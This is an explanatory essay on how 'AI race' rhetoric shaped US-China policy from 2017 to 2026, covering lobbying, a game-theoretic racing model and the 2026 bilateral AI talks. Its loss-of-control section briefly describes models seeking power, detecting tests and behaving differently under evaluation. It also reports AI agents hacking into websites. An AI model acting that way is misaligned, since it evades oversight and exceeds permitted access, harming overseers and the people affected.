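Governments act on what they believe about a rival, whether or not it is true. If American officials think China is racing to AGI, they may drop safety rules and cut off China's access to chips to stay ahead, and China may then start racing in response. Critics of race language worry about this effect at least as much as about whether the language is accurate. People in Washington have talked about an AI race since 2017, so there are now nine years of events to check this worry against.

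### How race talk took hold in Washington

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the contest to the space race. The New Yorker reports that Sam Altman sought billions of dollars in public money for OpenAI the same year, telling American intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

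Some researchers soon objected. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of both talking about a race and having one, including weaker safety and a greater chance of conflict.

The National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired, gave the idea official backing in 2021. It warned that the United States was underprepared for China's progress. It wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and work more closely with commercial developers, and called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration restricted chip exports the following year. After ChatGPT came out, some of its senior officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first.

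In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this as a sign that race thinking had taken hold in America.

President Trump kept calling AI a race but changed the policy. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" on its cover, yet at about the same time the administration resumed sales of some Nvidia chips to China (Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025). In September 2026 Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" At a summit in Shenzhen in November he promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, but also said it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it" (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

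### Who used the language, and what for

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim completed *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of how technology companies used the race with China to seek contracts, chip policies and lighter regulation. One of the four retold much of it in *Transformer*.

Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell AI to the armed forces, urged the Pentagon to spend more to counter China. Scale AI's Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in this period, and Scale AI got a $249 million deal in 2022. The timing doesn't prove that the warnings persuaded anyone, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI.

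Companies have used the race to argue for opposite policies on chips. Anthropic wants tight export controls so that China can't build powerful AI first. Nvidia calls the controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company's business, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell to them. Both companies can appeal to the race because they mean different things by winning it.

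American technology companies have used competition with China as an argument against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, including in its requests for faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms race story a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage.

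Warning that America will lose an AI race doesn't always work. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said America needed to avoid losing the AI arms race. The ban never became law, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025).

Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also supports the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. It has funded CSET and RAND, which the article says helped shape the Biden administration's thinking, and it once gave $30 million to OpenAI. The article criticises organisations that share its funder, which makes it more credible. But readers might expect a publication with this funder to be hard on companies that resist safety rules. Most of the article's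 examples come from public testimony, advertisements and official submissions, which anyone can check.

The critics are also not fully independent of one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2018 warning and the 2026 study. Abiri relies on his work, as do Rendall and colleagues.

Some advocates are sincere, as Transformer acknowledges. Wang marked Trump's inauguration in January 2025 with a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that America must win the "AI War". In November 2026, as Meta's AI chief, Wang published an essay warning that humans might not keep control of superintelligence and that researchers needed to leave the "default path". People can change their minds, or fear both China and the technology. An argument may also be correct even if the person making it stands to profit.

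### The case for talking about a race

Competition gets money and attention. A speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* said that the United States does very well, economically and politically, when it has a competitor, as it did with the Soviet Union, but thought that Americans rely on the idea too much because it is simple. Race language probably matters more for things only a government can provide, such as research grants and permits for power lines, than for private investment, which companies would make anyway for profit.

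A rival may also advance no matter what anyone calls the contest. China published its 2017 plan before talk of a race became common in Washington, and it has strong economic reasons to develop AI. If Chinese progress doesn't depend on American speeches, toning down the speeches won't slow it, and the United States might fall behind if it felt no urgency.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added a safety argument in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. A country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by slowing down to make its systems safe, whereas a country level with its rival would fall behind if it did the same. Aschenbrenner has since started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

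### How a race can erode safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk. If it is 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

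A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose e is 0.8 and teams A and B both know that A is more skilled by 0.2. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, B could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3. Winning would then be worth about 0.3 to B, while letting A win would be worth only 0.5 × (1 − e), or 0.1. B would therefore cut its safety to win, so A has to lower its own safety first, to 0.25. B could then win only by going below 0.05, and letting A win is already worth 0.25 × (1 − e), or 0.05, so B has nothing to gain. A wins at a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75 percent chance of disaster.

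In general, if A leads by Δ and both teams know it, A's safety level is

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

With the same lead, doubling the enmity, e, from 0.4 to 0.8 halves the winner's safety. A politician who persuades the country that coming second means ruin raises e, and could therefore make AI more dangerous without changing anyone's technology. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which amounts to setting e at 1 or higher.

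The last row supports Aschenbrenner, because doubling the lead makes the winner twice as safe. But the relevant lead is the one over the nearest rival. American developers are about six and a half months ahead of Chinese ones, but the top American laboratories overtake each other from month to month. Unless they can agree among themselves, none of them can slow down for long to work on safety without being overtaken. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding more teams can increase the danger.

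Their most surprising result is that knowing more about a rival's progress makes the race more dangerous on average. Suppose there are two teams, each equally likely to have any skill level from 0 to 1, and e is 1. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both know both skill levels, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent. With e at 0.5, the same knowledge raises the chance from zero to 42 percent. The danger grows because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety would win, while a team that knows neither skill level can't tell whether a cut would change the result. Knowledge makes the race safer only when it shows that one side is far ahead.

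This weakens the hope that two governments will calm down once they can see each other's programmes. It doesn't count against telling a rival about accidents, though, because the model only covers knowledge of skill.

In the model, the teams race only once and can't negotiate, inspect each other or punish cheating. Safety always slows a team down, although in reality a more reliable product may also sell better. The model shows how competition can make careful developers take risks, but its percentages are not estimates of real danger.

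### Three dangers of racing for superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race for superintelligence would put the United States at risk of losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of the AI.

The possibility of losing is a weak reason not to race, because a country that stays out can also fall behind. It matters only if China would stay out if the United States did. Rendall and colleagues think that China doesn't yet appear bent on superintelligence but might feel compelled to pursue it if the race narrative takes hold. If they were wrong about China, their advice to the United States would be harder to defend.

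War could start in several ways. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power that was losing ground might hand launch decisions to a machine. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. Because a country's AI is hard for outsiders to measure, two countries might both enter a confrontation expecting to win. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between China and the United States.

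The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues reply that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to use force. They concede that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war to prevent it.

They consider the loss of control the worst danger. Developers reward a model for what it does in training, but many goals can produce the same behaviour, and the model may act differently once it is in use. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources, so a superintelligence with the wrong goals might take resources that people need, even if it had no hostility towards people. Current models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them, which makes the problem harder to find.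 A race would encourage secrecy and leave less time to solve the problem.

Fearon objects that nobody can say anything useful about something that is, by definition, beyond our understanding. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. Viruses, for example, were hard to imagine before modern medicine. This is fair, but it doesn't show that the danger is likely. They quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident that AI systems seeking power pose a large existential risk, or that they pose none.

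They also reject Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and make AI safe afterwards, because it assumes that China wouldn't attack before America won and that the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety. Trump's remarks to reporters in September 2026 support their doubt about the second assumption. He claimed a lead of at least a year and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. If a government that believes it is a year ahead won't slow down, it is unclear how large a lead would persuade it to.

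Rendall and colleagues want governments to share methods for making AI safe, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits if a rival loses control of its AI. But a safety method can also make a model more capable. RAND's example of a method worth stealing is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make AI follow human wishes.

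### Would fewer rules help a country win?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* examines whether giving up the rules would make a country safer if there were a race, not whether there is one. Giving them up would make the country safer only if extra speed produced a lasting lead, the rules slowed developers down substantially, and the lead was worth more than the protection lost.

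Abiri argues that a lead wouldn't last, citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. Percentages on such scales are a poor measure, and the gap hasn't disappeared. But Chinese developers usually match American models within months, so a country that permanently abolished a rule for a temporary lead would lose more than it gained.

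Abiri's argument that good rules can speed up innovation has weaker support. Abiri notes that much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation. One review Abiri cites found that such regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness, but car makers, unlike AI developers, don't compete over capabilities that double every few months. At the pace METR measured, after a three-month halt to all work, a developer's models could handle tasks only a little over half as long as they could have without the halt. A test before release would set the developer back much less, because it could keep training its next model while the testers examined the finished one.

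Abiri also argues that deregulation makes a country less safe, bringing more disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, easier access to biological weapons later, and finally AGI that nobody can control. One country's rules don't bind another's developers, though, so an American safety test wouldn't stop someone from downloading a dangerous Chinese model. It would still reduce the danger from American models, which are the most capable and which Chinese developers allegedly copy. To address the remaining danger, governments would have to agree on rules, but Abiri thinks the race story has reduced international efforts to nonbinding declarations.

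### What did the two governments do in 2026?

Race talk has not made cooperation between the United States and China impossible. On 8 September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Yet later that month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led a dialogue on AI, the first held within the two countries' regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

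At the Washington summit that followed, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's foreign ministry kept calling it AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Such a channel could be useful. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents got into a Chinese power company's network in the same way, Beijing might think it was under attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it wasn't under attack.

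Neither government has said what counts as an incident. Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and hackers who don't work for a state, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a Chinese commentary account linked to state television, wrote that a verbal promise wasn't enough and called for rules on which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. By mid-November, official statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

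Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he described the agreement as covering any "major military operation" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first wording would rule out a drone that picks its own target after jamming cuts its radio link, but the second might allow it if an officer had approved the operation as a whole.

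The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff (2026). China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, and VOA found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Xi had made a narrower but much clearer promise in November 2024, when he agreed with President Biden that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* recalls.

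| Commitment | Who announced it | What is unclear | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing AI dialogue (September) | Both governments | The agenda and any intended results | Whether officials meet |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Both governments | What counts as an incident, who answers, what follows | Very little until someone uses it |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November) | Bessent for the United States; China mentioned only human control of AI in general | Which decisions, and how much involvement | Nothing so far |

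Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be difficult even if both governments cooperated, because an inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software will require human approval in a war.

The two sides scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, but it is unclear whether it took place. Bessent had expected the talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. In an article for the Chinese news site Caixin three days before the scheduled date, Abiri also suggested that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

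Meanwhile the competition over chips intensified. On 16 November the Trump administration announced its rule against Chinese companies using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, and the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's summary of the meeting didn't mention chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department helped write the rule, so the official in charge of the AI talks was also helping to tighten the controls.

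### Has the prophecy fulfilled itself?

A group of British experts argued in June 2026 that the arms race framing is powerful more because it can be self-fulfilling than because it is accurate (Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*). The best direct evidence is an anecdote. In July 2025 Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant remarked that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The framing would fulfil itself in this way, but the evidence is one person's remark, which Transformer reports at second hand.

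At the summits, however, believing in a race may have made cooperation easier, because Trump also believed he was winning. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead gave him more freedom to approve the talks. A president who thought China had caught up might have refused. Still, Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, and the agreements so far don't limit what either country may build.

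The effect of the word "race" is also hard to separate from the effect of the policies. China has good reason to make its own chips when the United States restricts sales, whatever American officials call the contest. Talk of a race helped justify those restrictions, so it may have affected China indirectly, but the Biden administration might have imposed them anyway for military reasons.

Race language has visibly shaped American policy, from the 2021 commission's advice to the Action Plan. There is much less evidence that it has changed China's goals. After nine years of such language, the Chinese government still has no declared AGI target and hasn't pooled the country's chips.
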